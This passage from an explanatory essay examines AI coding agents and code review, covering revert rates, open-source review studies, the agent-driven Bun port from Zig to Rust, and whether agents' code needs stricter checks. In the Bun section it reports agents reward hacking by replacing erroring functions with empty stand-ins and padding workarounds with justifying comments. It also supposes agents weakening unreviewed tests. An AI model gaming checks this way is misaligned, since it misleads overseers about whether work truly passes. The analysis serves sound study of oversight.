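If the share of changes with flaws doubled from 4% to 8% while the share of flawed changes that people noticed and reverted fell from 50% to 25%, the revert rate would stay at 2%. The share noticed could plausibly fall when fewer people read the code. The deleted access check wouldn't show up in the revert rate until someone found the leak.

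Even at a flat revert rate, more changes mean more reverts. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level at this company, although pull requests rose faster. The study counted revert pull requests without tracing which changes they undid, so it can't show whether AI-written changes were reverted less often than human ones. He and colleagues also found no unusual number of follow-up fixes within two weeks, but they accept that both measures miss security incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

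This was one company with unlimited AI budgets. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that in popular repositories, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost no code without review, whether people or agents had written it. Both findings can be true if a few large projects account for most of the unreviewed changes. Some people also review code without leaving a comment.

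Studies differ on whether agents' changes take longer to merge. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes in open source merged faster on average than people's, possibly because their scope was narrower.

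Projects that merge changes without review seem to skip it more often for changes that look less risky. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that these projects skipped review for 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of agents' changes to tests. Leaving test changes unreviewed is riskier than it looks. They can't break the product directly, but if an agent weakens a test and nobody reads the change, every later check that relies on that test is weaker too.

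### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and many companies depend on it. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors that Zig's allows. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in the project looking good.

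A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 2,000 hours to read the million lines the port added. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but relied mainly on a series of checks:

1. He and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude worked out when the program should free each piece of memory. Other copies of Claude reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them too.
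2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
3. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
4. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in batches.
5. The agents then fixed failures until Bun's existing tests passed on all six platforms. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on either version, and on one platform they made nearly 1.4 million individual checks.
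6. Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped.

The agents still deviated. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, a clear case of reward hacking. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both problems stopped within a few hours. He didn't have to predict the shortcut, because he was reading the agents' output and the empty functions would have failed the tests later anyway.

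The reviewers caught bugs that the compiler had accepted, including one in which the Rust code freed memory that another part of the program was still going to use. By 8 July, however, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. In one, the original code called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks an assumption while the program runs. Zig runs that function in every build, but the Rust equivalent runs it only in debug builds, so release builds stopped updating correctly for some web developers. In another, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048, which reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle from about 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

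Nineteen known regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is very few for such a fast rewrite. Sumner says all 19 have been fixed and that the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. Prisma, a database company, provided some outside support for this when it found that a memory leak in the old version did not appear in the Rust one. But the count of 19 covers only regressions that someone had noticed, and most users hadn't received the port at that point.

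The release was gradual. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison found evidence of it in his own installation a month later. Bun also offered a preview version to anyone willing to test it. The first stable release came on 20 August, about three months after the merge (Bun, 2026). The code, which agents had written in days, was therefore used for months before the company recommended it to everyone.

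The port is good evidence that a team can use agents on a huge change without reading every line, if its other checks are strong enough. Few teams have checks that strong. Bun already had a working program that defined the right behaviour and a very large set of tests that didn't depend on the new code, while a new billing feature has neither. If the billing team ported its program to Rust, the agents and their reviewers could see from the old `load_invoice` that the access check belonged there. But someone would have to remember to ask for the check if the team wanted a new way to download invoices.

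### Should agents' code face stricter checks than people's?

The simplest argument for holding code from agents and people to the same standards is that a missing access check leaks the same invoices whoever removed it. Kraishan's figures also support this, since some agents did better than people and others did worse, so a rule for "AI code" would treat very different tools alike. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because many changes are written partly by a person and partly by an agent. If only labelled changes get stricter checks, engineers in a hurry have a reason to leave the label off.

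A higher volume of changes is a reason for stricter checks, even if agents make mistakes no more often than people. A company that makes 3.1 times as many changes would have to cut the share of flawed changes that get through by about two thirds to keep the total number of flaws level. Once output rises, this argument supports stricter checks on all changes, including those written by people, because every flaw adds to the total regardless of which change it is in.

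*Correlated errors* are more specific to agents. A programmer who misunderstands access control makes that mistake in their own work, whereas a model with the same weakness may make it for every team that uses the model. Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six agents wrote working, secure code for 44% of the tasks. If the agents' successes had been independent, the figure would have been about 76%. Differences in task difficulty would produce the same pattern among people, but a company that relies on a second agent to make up for the first still gets less protection than it might expect.

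This matters for *using one model to review another*. Adding a different model helps somewhat. Fable 5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, and at least one of Fable 5 and Sol succeeded on 36%, though a team would need a way to tell which version was secure. However, the benchmark tested writing code, and models may be better at finding flaws than at avoiding them. For example, the models that Jaiswal and colleagues tested could spot a misleading note when asked directly. Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, and they still found serious bugs. So a review by the same model is worth having, especially in a separate context with instructions to look for faults. But it is a weak substitute for an independent test or a human reviewer when the flaw depends on something neither copy was told, such as who may see an invoice.

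*Loss of understanding* is harder to measure. A colleague who deletes an access check may later remember that the statement job was crashing, but an agent's run is over by the time anyone asks, and there may be no record of the reason unless someone saved the log. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, on changes with and without traceable AI use. That suggests people are paying less attention, though it doesn't measure how well they understand the code. Sumner's team avoided much of the problem by keeping the Rust code close to the Zig code they already knew.

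The best policy is probably to choose checks based on what a change could damage, regardless of who wrote it. Any change to `load_invoice`, for example, would need the test with two customers and approval from someone who can explain who is allowed to see an invoice, while a change to the colour of a button would need neither. This policy avoids arguments about who wrote the code and also protects against human mistakes.

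But the same written rules can give agents' code less protection in practice. Many teams have never written down why the access check exists, because the people who changed that code already knew. An agent may not know, and a reviewer with 40 other changes to approve may not think to tell it. Before letting agents work on the billing code, a team would have to turn that knowledge into tests and permissions. Arguably, it should have done this for its human programmers too.
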